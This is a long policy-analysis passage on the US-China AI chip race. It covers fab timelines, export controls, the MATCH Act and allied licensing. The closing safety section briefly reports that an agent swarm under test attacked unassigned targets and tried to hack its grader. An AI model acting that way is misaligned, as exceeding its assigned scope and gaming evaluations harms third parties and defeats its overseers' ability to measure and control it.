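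It is also uncertain how much American fab construction the Act caused. TSMC announced its Arizona site two years before the Act passed, though it expected a subsidy. It later raised its planned investment from 65 billion dollars to 165 billion in March 2025 and 265 billion in July 2026, without a further grant. The company cites strong demand from American customers. The tax credit and the threat of tariffs on imported chips probably mattered too, since both make a fab in Phoenix more attractive relative to one in Taiwan.

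### Where the plants stand

Large investment figures are a poor guide to when chips will come out. At the December ceremony, President Trump gave TSMC's total as 365 billion dollars. Stein (2026) reports in *Trump Breaks Ground On Largest Foreign Investment In US History* that the company corrected this to 265 billion, because he had counted July's 100 billion twice. The money is for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

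The first fab makes 4-nanometre chips, one or two generations behind the newest. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits, though many observers had doubted that a high-cost American plant would. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. Chen also reports that machines are due to start arriving at the third fab in September 2027. TSMC officially aims to start production there by the end of the decade, but the second fab's schedule allows less than a year between the first machines arriving and production starting, so the third could be running in 2028 or 2029.

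In 2025 Intel began making chips in Arizona on 18A, its most advanced process, which competes with TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The United States therefore has some leading-edge production, but so far Intel has used it mostly for its own processors. Intel has also delayed the opening of its large Ohio site to 2030 or 2031. Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, was first supposed to open in 2024. The company moved the date to 2026 and in July 2025 won a 16.5-billion-dollar order from Tesla. As of December 2025, the memory maker Micron planned to get its first wafers from a new fab in Idaho in mid-2027 and from its New York site around 2030.

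| Plant | What it makes | Status or target |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16, a later process | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth fab | Advanced processors | Site preparation in July 2026 |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Advanced processors | Ground broken in December 2026, no date |
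| Intel Arizona | 18A, about 2 nm | Producing since 2025 |
| Intel Ohio | Advanced processors | 2030 or 2031 |
| Samsung Texas | 2 nm | Planned for 2026 |
| Micron Idaho, first new fab | Memory | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron New York | Memory | Around 2030 |

In the best-known forecast, published in 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, and Boston Consulting Group expected the United States to have 28 per cent of the world's capacity for processors below 10 nanometres by 2032, up from none in 2022. The lobby wanted Congress to renew the subsidies, so it had a reason to show that they worked, but TSMC has since more than tripled its American plans. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below would eventually be in Arizona. On either figure, most leading-edge chips would still come from Asia in the early 2030s.

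### Packaging

The American share of all advanced chip production is a poor guide to its share of AI chip production, because AI chips take up a small part of TSMC's wafers. Nvidia's B300 uses two processor dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each, and about 60 such dies fit on a wafer. If 70 to 90 per cent of them work, a wafer yields 21 to 27 B300s. The Institute for Progress estimates American output in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, which would require 21,000 to 27,000 wafers a month at those yields. TSMC originally planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month for its first Arizona fab, which uses the same family of processes as the B300.

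One fab could therefore supply most of a year's American AI chips at the 2026 rate, if TSMC used it for nothing else. That would mean turning away Apple and AMD, and Nvidia's next generation uses a 3-nanometre process that Arizona won't have until the second half of 2027. Still, the calculation suggests that the shortage of American wafers in a Taiwan crisis could be less severe than the headline share implies.

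The finished dies would still have to go to a plant that packages them with high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. When Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, in October 2025, the dies still had to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

American packaging will take a few more years. Amkor, a packaging company, is building a plant near TSMC's site and planned to start production in early 2028. SK Hynix aims to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana from the second half of 2028. TSMC's $265 billion plan includes two packaging plants. Intel already runs an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico, but moving a finished design there requires adapting and retesting it, which takes many months.

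Until about 2028, a stoppage in Taiwan would cut off most new American AI chips even if the Arizona fab ran at full speed. An extra packaging plant would now probably protect supply more than an extra fab, and it costs much less. Memory is the other part that Arizona doesn't make, but most of it comes from South Korea and would be at risk only if a war spread.

### Electric power

Chips add to the lead only if there is electricity to run them. A B300 draws about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Running all 6.89 million B300-equivalents in the United States would take about 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of 14 large nuclear reactors, and next year's chips would add to that.

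The Energy Information Administration reported in February 2026 that developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts of generating capacity during the year. More than a quarter was batteries, which store power but do not generate it. About half was solar, which delivers around a quarter of its rated output on average, so the new solar farms would supply roughly 11 gigawatts. The rest of the economy will need part of that, and old power stations are closing. In July 2025 the Department of Energy assumed that data centres would add about 50 gigawatts to demand by 2030.

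Connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it. Power projects that opened in 2023 had typically asked to join the grid about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, while a developer can finish a data centre in one or two years. Some developers have put gas turbines on their own land to avoid the wait, but turbine makers already have years of orders to fill.

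On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Stein describes it as an overhaul of federal permitting that also covers how data centres connect to the grid, and reports that it is expected to bring up to 1.5 trillion dollars in new investment. It is too early to know whether that investment will happen. Faster permits should help projects that already have money and equipment, and can start to help within a year or two, well before a fab begun today could open.

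### Federal research

The CHIPS Act's research money centred on one large project, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. It was meant to give companies and universities a shared production line for testing new materials, machines and chip designs, which few of them could afford alone. The Biden administration chose Natcast, a new non-profit, to run it with up to 7.4 billion dollars, and picked sites in New York, California and Arizona. The New York site would have given researchers access to EUV machines.

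In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took back Natcast's funding, saying that the previous administration had set it up unlawfully and filled it with political allies. Natcast laid off most of its staff. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the Commerce Department's laboratories, took over the funds and invited companies to propose separate projects that would give the government shares or other returns. The law's research budget remained, but the shared centre that Congress had described did not open on schedule.

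The first well-known project under the new approach is in lithography. Today's EUV machines make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into glowing plasma. This wastes most of the energy, and the brightness of the light limits how many wafers a machine can print in an hour. xLight, an American start-up, wants to use a free-electron laser instead, in which a particle accelerator sends electrons through rows of magnets that make them swerve and give off light. One accelerator could supply several machines with brighter light.

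In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight in return for a stake. The company hoped to print its first wafers in 2028 at the research site in Albany, New York. If xLight succeeds, its accelerator would raise the output of ASML's machines but not replace them, because xLight makes neither the mirrors nor the rest of the machine. A fab would have to rely on a single accelerator for many machines at once, so volume use before the 2030s looks unlikely.

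The Genesis Mission, which President Trump started by executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data sets into one platform where AI systems can propose and test ideas. It aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years, though nobody has yet shown how to measure or achieve that. Semiconductors are one of its priority fields, and the department announced over 320 million dollars for early projects that December. The mission is one of the few programmes that would use the American lead in compute to produce something other than better AI models, and it needs no new factory.

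Basic science has fared worse. The CHIPS Act authorised about 81 billion dollars for the National Science Foundation (NSF) over five years, or about 16 billion a year, but an authorisation only sets an upper limit, and Congress decides each year how much to provide. For 2026 the White House asked for about 3.9 billion dollars. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided 8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before and about half of what the Act had authorised. Jensen argues in *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, a CSIS commentary, that no amount of export controls can make up for cuts to science and a broken education and immigration system.

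Companies fared better, because the law that raised the factory credit also lets them deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they spend the money. A new White House strategy includes semiconductors and AI among its 14 technologies, and Mondaq's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* says the strategy is likely to shape federal research budgets for 2028. By some forecasts, money from a 2028 budget would reach laboratories near the end of the time the controls buy, and most research takes many more years to change how fabs make chips.

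### Engineers and visas

Around 40 per cent of highly skilled workers in the American chip industry were born abroad. The industry association estimated in 2023 that the country would be short of 67,000 technicians, engineers and computer scientists by 2030. Training a process engineer to doctoral level takes most of a decade, so immigration is the only large source of extra engineers in the time that export controls provide.

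Policy has instead made it harder to hire skilled workers from abroad. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on each new application for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, initially for a year. The government later said the payment does not apply to people already in the country who change from a student visa, so it falls mostly on experienced engineers abroad, whom a new fab needs while it installs machines and raises its yield. Large firms can transfer existing staff on other visas, but a fab's small suppliers often have no foreign branch to transfer them from.

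That same month, immigration officers detained more than 300 South Korean workers at a battery plant site in Georgia. Many were there to set up equipment. The United States was asking Korean and Taiwanese companies to build factories, but it had no simple visa for the specialists who get a new plant running.

### The argument that lost sales starve research

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations, argues that the controls weaken American research. Chip companies use sales of each generation of chips to pay for the next. *Overly Stringent Export Controls*, an ITIF paper, argues that the American market alone is too small to fund this work, and cites the 5.5 billion dollars that Nvidia expected to lose in 2025 when Washington stopped sales of the H20. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*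 adds that American sales in China also keep Chinese chipmakers from growing at home. CounterPunch's *The Chip War Against China is Failing* (2026) points out that Beijing can cover its chipmakers' losses, while the market would punish an American firm for similar losses.

In November 2025, ITIF used a model to estimate that losing all sales in China would reduce American chip companies' revenue by about 77 billion dollars in the first year and their research spending by about 14 billion, or 24 per cent. That yearly fall in research spending is more than the 11 billion dollars the CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department for research in total.

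These figures imply that companies cut research spending by 18 cents for every dollar of sales they lose, close to the share of revenue that the American chip industry spends on research. The model thus treats research as a fixed share of sales. It also describes a complete break with China, whereas the controls cover advanced AI chips, certain memory and some equipment, but not most ordinary chips.

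The controls have hit Nvidia more directly than any other company, yet its sales have grown faster than ITIF's reasoning would suggest. *Fortune* reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 26 July was 96.2 billion dollars, up 106 per cent from a year earlier. That increase of about 49 billion dollars is nearly two-thirds of the annual loss ITIF modelled for the whole industry. Nvidia forecast revenue of 108 billion dollars for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre chips to China.

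Selling to China would probably have added little to Nvidia's research spending. In the year to January 2026 Nvidia spent about 18 billion dollars on research and returned about 41 billion to its shareholders, so it was not short of money. It also could not have made many more chips. At the December ceremony TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told his largest customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you". While TSMC's factories are full, a chip for a Chinese customer mostly means one fewer for an American one, and Nvidia's total revenue hardly changes.

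Beijing's refusal of the H200s also accounts for part of the loss. ITIF's president, Castro (2026), blames the controls for that refusal in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. Whatever the reason for the refusal, looser American rules would not bring back all of the lost revenue in ITIF's model.

Equipment makers have a stronger case than Nvidia that losing Chinese sales would hurt them. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each got roughly 40 per cent of their sales from China in 2024, and a boom elsewhere could not have replaced those sales at once. Broader research gives their case some support. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* cites a 2024 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which found that American suppliers lost revenue, profit and market value once their Chinese customers came under controls, because they could not easily find other buyers. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 US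 Census Bureau paper on the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia, found that affected firms also exported less of other products and to other countries, and that their average payroll fell.

Neither of these studies measured whether research suffered. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the research budgets, patents and earnings calls of 30 leading chip firms in the United States and allied countries since 2017 and found no substantial evidence of harm. Both sets of findings could be right if firms accept lower profits and protect their research. Another possible explanation is that China bought unusually large amounts of older equipment in those years, but such purchases would not protect the toolmakers if Washington also banned DUV machines and servicing. ITIF's objection deserves more weight for that ban than for the controls on Nvidia's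 chips, and Congress could address it by paying for toolmakers' research directly.

ITIF's alternative is to bar sales to Chinese organisations that threaten national security and let other Chinese customers order each new chip six or 12 months after its release. Because Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, a six-month wait would let Chinese firms buy the best chips on the market for about half of each cycle, and the compute gap would shrink as far as Beijing and TSMC's capacity allowed. The policy would give up most of the time the controls buy in order to solve a problem that Nvidia does not currently have.

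### Wessner's programme

Charles Wessner, a CSIS adviser who has studied chip policy for decades, accepts much of the critics' case against export controls but would keep them. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), he concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants to pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

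In testimony to a House subcommittee in April, Wessner (2026) asked for more power generation, a modernised grid, and permits that are faster and easier to predict. He wants Congress to fund the NSF and NIST and to expand shared research sites such as NY CREATES in Albany, which offers small firms equipment they could not buy themselves. He would give foreign students who earn science and engineering degrees in the United States a green card at graduation, so that they can stay and work permanently. He would also keep and perhaps enlarge the tax credit, extend training through community colleges and apprenticeships, and bring more advanced packaging to the United States.

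The testimony includes no sums or dates for any of this, and the dates matter most when a country has limited time. The timetables in the right-hand column are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Wessner's proposal | When it could start to add chips, compute or skills |
|---|---|
| Green cards for foreign graduates | Within a year, as graduates stay |
| Faster permits and more power | One to five years |
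| Advanced packaging at home | Two to three years |
| Apprenticeships and technical training | Two to four years |
| Keeping the factory tax credit | Four to five years, when new fabs open |
| Shared research sites, NSF and NIST | Five years or more |

Granting green cards is the fastest measure and among the cheapest, since it costs the government almost nothing, but it faces the strongest political resistance. The tax credit is slow to produce chips, but Congress has to decide on it first because companies are choosing now where to put the fabs that will open in 2031. Research, last in the table, takes the longest to produce results, so its value depends most on how long the competition lasts.

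## Keeping allies aligned and selling them American AI

Until more factories open at home, the American lead in chips depends on companies in Asia and Europe. Their governments can prolong the lead by matching American export controls, so that a Chinese buyer whom Washington turns away cannot buy from a Dutch or Japanese supplier. Other countries matter as customers. If they build their data centres and public services on American chips and models while Chinese firms are short of chips, they may stay with American suppliers after the shortage ends. In late 2026 Washington was pursuing both aims, and in South-East Asia it was requiring licences for sales to the same customers it was trying to win.

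### Why one missing partner can defeat a control

A ban that covers two-thirds of the supply of a product achieves much less than two-thirds of its purpose, because China can buy from the remaining suppliers. Suppose three countries each make a third of the world's etching machines, and two of them ban sales to China. Companies in the third country can expand, so after a year or two Chinese fabs have about as many machines as before, and companies in the other two countries have lost their Chinese revenue to competitors.

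Washington could hold back advanced Chinese chipmaking by controlling a single kind of machine, as long as every government with a supplier joined in and Chinese firms couldn't make the machine themselves. A fab needs lithography, etching, deposition and inspection, and it can't make up for a missing lithography machine with extra etching machines. Immersion DUV lithography comes closest to meeting these conditions. ASML makes most of the machines and Nikon makes the rest, so the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments would be enough. Etching machines, by contrast, come from several American and Japanese companies and, increasingly, from Chinese ones.

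The United States imposed its controls alone in October 2022. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the first Dutch rules on DUV machines that September, which gave Chinese fabs most of a year to order ahead. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The late start explains only part of that rise, because ASML was also filling a backlog of orders and the first Dutch rules did not cover older immersion models.

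| Partner | What its firms sell that China needs | Controls so far |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | No EUV sales since 2019; licences for the best immersion DUV machines since 2023, for older ones since 2024 and for some inspection machines since 2025 |
| Japan | Machines for etching, coating, cleaning and lithography | Licences for 23 kinds of equipment since July 2023 |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Mainly American rules, which have covered foreign-made HBM since December 2024 |
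| Taiwan | Chips made to order | American rules on foundries since 2020; Taiwanese licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |

Dutch and Japanese officials decide on licences themselves. Japan's list doesn't name China, but requires a licence for any destination outside a group of 42 friendly countries. In December 2024 BIS exempted both countries from its new rule on foreign-made equipment because they had their own controls, but it did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. South Korea is also less able to object, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory fabs in China that need American machines, and for 2026 BIS gave them only a one-year approval to bring those machines in.

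The largest remaining difference is in maintenance. American rules bar American citizens and companies from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML's engineers have largely continued to service the DUV machines those fabs already own.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would remove such differences by setting allies a deadline. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate version in April 2026. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The administration would have 150 days after enactment to win comparable restrictions from allied governments, and up to 90 more under certain conditions. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would itself have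 to restrict the foreign manufacturers. The bill covers immersion DUV machines and would also require licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese sites.

Commerce could probably enforce this against ASML, which relies on American parts such as the lasers its San Diego subsidiary builds for its DUV machines. But the more often Washington uses this power, the more reason foreign toolmakers have to replace their American parts.

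The deadline also gives Chinese fabs time to stockpile. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the negotiating period could last until late August 2027. At the 2024 and 2025 rate of about 90 machines a year, Chinese fabs could import another 59 in those eight months, adding about a fifth to the roughly 300 capable machines they already have. Their purchases seem to have slowed in 2026, so 59 is probably too high an estimate of ordinary demand, but buyers stockpiled ahead of the last two rounds of Dutch rules.

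Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Eastland relies on unnamed people close to the talks, and nobody had published the final text.

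Two other bills are due to go into the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B300, to China for at least 18 months. Its provisions against remote access could also settle part of the dispute over whether BIS had the power to issue its November rule. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a tracking mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. In 2025 Nvidia's lobbying helped remove a similar bill at the same stage. The company was in a weaker position this time because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in November over his ties to a suspected Chinese agent at Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. China denies the allegation, and Huang returned after 11 days.

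#### Servicing

Under the Senate text, Commerce would have refused licences for servicing as a matter of policy. Eastland reports that negotiators have softened this, so toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. How much this changes in practice depends on how Commerce decides the applications.

A servicing ban would act much faster than a sales ban. Light sources wear out and alignment drifts, so a lithography machine without spare parts and skilled technicians produces fewer good wafers within months. But Hindustan Times reports a warning from Lithos Graphein, the pseudonymous lithography veteran, that machines ASML could no longer service would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, which could then hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and extract their data. A licence requirement at least lets officials keep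 ASML's engineers in fabs that make ordinary chips and withdraw them from fabs that make AI processors. This only works if officials can tell which fabs are which, and Chinese buyers have often disguised who they are.

#### What ASML and other firms would lose

ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025, according to Zhang. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to 9 billion dollars. In January ASML forecast sales of 34 to 39 billion euros for the year. A fifth of that is 7 to 8 billion euros, so a 9-billion-dollar loss would be almost everything ASML sells in China. The real loss would probably be smaller, because fabs outside China are expanding and need many of the same machines. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron get a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML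 does.

The Hindustan Times article opposes the bill, arguing that it would also hurt other industries. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. The article argues that a ban would achieve little, since only about 40 per cent of the chips are usable when Chinese fabs make advanced designs on older machines, and one analyst thinks they cannot shrink the designs any further.

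But if Chinese fabs have reached their limit, a ban would stop them from making up for low yields with more machines. Nick Brown's case for the ban rests on this, since he expects Chinese output to lag far behind if fabs have only their existing machines. The critics are mostly describing the next few years, when a ban would change little. Their stronger point is that a ban would help Chinese toolmakers, whose share of equipment sales in China grew from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, the broker Bernstein estimates. Some of that growth came while foreign machines were still on sale, so a ban can't have caused all of it.

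#### The Dutch response

The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing in November. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants Congress to scrap the bill.

This opposition matters even if Commerce can compel ASML. Dutch officials see the orders, know which fabs have which machines and can question ASML's staff. American enforcement would be much weaker without their help, so a voluntary Dutch ban would work better than an imposed one with the same text. The bill's supporters can reply that Chinese fabs were able to buy hundreds of machines during three years of voluntary negotiation. A deadline may also help a Dutch minister who privately favours a ban, since he could blame Washington for the ban.

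### Whether Beijing would retaliate with rare earths

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, missiles and chip-making machines. In 2025 it restricted their export, and factories in several countries ran short. Defenders of the MATCH Act have to explain why China would not respond by restricting exports again. ChinaTalk's October episode with Brown argues that a gradual, long-term restriction may be less likely to set off another crisis.

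The case is plausible because a ban on new machines leaves Chinese factories running their existing ones and only reduces growth several years later. Cutting off rare earths, by contrast, hurts foreign buyers at once and pushes them to open mines and refineries elsewhere, so Beijing weakens the threat each time it carries it out.

Past cases give the argument some support. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their first DUV rules, Beijing announced export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, one day after Washington issued rules on HBM and equipment, Beijing banned sales of both metals to the United States. It restricted rare earths only in response to larger shocks, first the tariffs of April 2025 and then an American rule that September which extended the blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries overnight. After Trump and Xi met in October,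 Washington suspended the September rule and Beijing suspended its response to it.

Beijing has thus answered every major equipment control, but with narrower measures. Four cases are a small sample, and the MATCH Act isn't especially gradual, since its deadline could end sales and endanger servicing on a single day. The softer servicing terms make it fit the argument better. Retaliation could also fall on the Netherlands rather than the United States. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, China blocked exports of the company's chips, and European carmakers ran short of parts within weeks.

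### Selling American chips and models abroad

Customers tend to stay with a computing system once they have trained staff and written software for it, so the United States can use its lead in chips to win long-term customers. Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips for China, so it has few to sell abroad, and countries that build data centres now will mostly buy American chips.

America's advantage is much weaker in models than in chips. Chinese labs let anyone download many of their best models for free, and these run well on Nvidia's chips. A government can buy an American data centre and run a Chinese model in it, so selling chips alone would not make other countries dependent on American AI.

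The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, aims to sell American AI abroad in "full-stack" packages of chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care and farming. The order directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose these packages, which federal agencies can then support with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Packages still need any export licence that the rules require.

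The first large deals came from talks between governments. Trump announced agreements on data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, two months before the order. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The combined maximum is about 1 per cent of IFP's estimate of American output in 2026, so sales on this scale hardly reduce the chips available at home, and the larger risk is that Chinese firms rent the exported chips.

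#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of governments that the State Department formed to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Hudson Institute (2026) lists the group's founding signatories in December 2025 as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom, and says Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon afterwards. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which supply the most important machines and chips, were not among the founders.

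Pax Silica grew quickly at a summit in Washington in June 2026. The European Commission signed for the European Union (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and ten new countries joined that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). By August the group had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026). Thirty-five governments, possibly including some of those 25, had signed a separate statement that favours policies for growth over strict regulation of AI.

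The declaration commits members to cooperate but does not oblige them to match any American export control. The European Commission signed it while opposing the bill that would impose matching controls. The projects are at an early stage, and so far it is easier to count members than anything they have built or bought because of their membership. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, announced Pax Pass, a planned platform for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama.

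### Licences for the customers Washington is courting

The licence requirement in the November 2026 rule applies to Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, as well as to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also applies to the United Arab Emirates, another Pax Silica signatory, except in preapproved deals.

BIS decides applications case by case and considers how well the country controls its exports and cooperates with American officials, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, limits on other kinds of chips, or lower standing under American export rules.

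The immediate effect was harsher than case-by-case review suggests. In late November Nvidia paused deliveries of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, and manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro told customers that their orders would not go ahead. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* reports that Washington had not yet clearly explained how cloud providers should apply, even though the 90-day deadline for existing operators had already started.

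The exemption for companies with an American parent could give American cloud firms an advantage over other operators, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). The sales drive can therefore continue, since Microsoft or Google can still build data centers in Johor and rent out computing power, but a Malaysian company that wants to own the same chips has to wait for Washington's approval.

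#### How the five governments have responded

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to let American officials carry out checks in the country, but said Singapore would not itself enforce other countries' controls. He also said that most chips Nvidia records as sales to Singapore never arrive there. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* cites 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Ministers therefore worry less about lost trade than about chip supplies for local data centres, and Singapore and the United States have agreed to work on "trusted access" for them.

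Malaysia has more at stake, since data centres and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion of the 350.4 billion ringgit in investment that it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government promised to tell operators not to serve blacklisted firms and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects of the American requirements once it had them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

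On 1 December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may go only to the United States, but he rejected any rule that would stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). This dispute is more about factories than data centres, but it suggests a limit to how far Malaysia would follow a general policy of matching American controls.

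Indonesia called itself both a friend of the United States and nonaligned. JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) lists three measures Indonesia had prepared by 27 November: a common position across ministries, stricter oversight of data centres, and talks with Washington about licences. Its communications ministry is urging operators to check both who their customers are and what they use the computing power for, which is close to what BIS wants.

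Before the rule appeared, Thailand's prime minister predicted that such a policy would hardly affect his country. Afterwards, a vice minister for commerce promised to act against data centres that re-export chips and warned that new projects without American approval might never be finished. Brazilian officials showed the least alarm. They were considering challenging the rule but recognised that American control of the chip supply leaves them few options, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

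#### How much the two aims conflict

The economic damage looks modest so far. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that a six-month disruption that postponed a quarter of ongoing construction would reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, and the economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Individual operators may suffer more. In UDN's *美國收緊AI晶片管制*, a manager at a Chinese engineering firm in Bangkok said that some potential clients had suspended projects. He also said he had heard of owners who wanted to sell their data centres but might find no buyers without chips.

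The same manager said that Thailand's data-centre industry had grown quickly mainly because Chinese customers invested there. IFP forecast in October that about three-quarters of China's overseas AI computing would be in South-East Asia by the end of 2026. Much of the region's demand for American chips was therefore Chinese demand, and one purpose of the rule is to cut it off. Losing that demand doesn't mean that Washington is losing Malaysian or Thai customers who would otherwise have built on American AI.

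The conflict is real for local companies with no Chinese tenants, which now face delay and uncertainty that American-owned competitors avoid. Their governments have reason to wonder whether Washington will change the rules again. Helberg said on 1 December that only trusted partners would keep their access, but that he looked forward to working with Singapore and Indonesia on secure exports of American AI, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). Washington has not yet defined "trusted" clearly enough for a data-centre company in Jakarta to plan around.

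The five governments have mostly cooperated because they have nowhere else to buy enough chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement within days. A similar announcement would be harder to withdraw in the 2030s if Huawei could deliver in volume. The licences therefore do Washington the least harm now, and they will do the least lasting harm if BIS quickly approves operators that can show who their customers are. Nvidia now requires smaller cloud companies abroad to use its tracking software, which should make that easier to prove.

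## Slowing down to spend part of the lead on safety

More factories and loyal allies would lengthen the American lead, but American companies could choose to spend part of it on safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead of China, American companies could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead.

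Amodei thought that China would misuse powerful AI if it got there first, and that American companies might build dangerous systems if they hurried. Opponents of safety laws say that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down, and he called this "absolutely correct". But a country that gets ahead by holding its rival back has more time to be careful than one that gets ahead by working faster. Amodei therefore saw export controls as a way to make time for caution, though he said the plan might prove futile.

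The plan works only if the lead exists and officials can measure it. The leading companies also have to give up part of it. Safety researchers have to achieve more with the extra months, and Chinese labs must not use those months to catch up.

### From an example to a proposed law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for an actual slowdown. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. His other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked targets nobody had assigned and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers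 across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to pause for six months. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone effectively. Studying their alignment, meaning how well an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use the time: running training and security with fewer mistakes, improving alignment, studying what happens inside models, and testing them for longer.

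Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Most careful estimates put the whole American lead in models at six to 12 months, so American companies could not get that much time by spending their lead. China would have to slow down too, or the lead would have to grow first.

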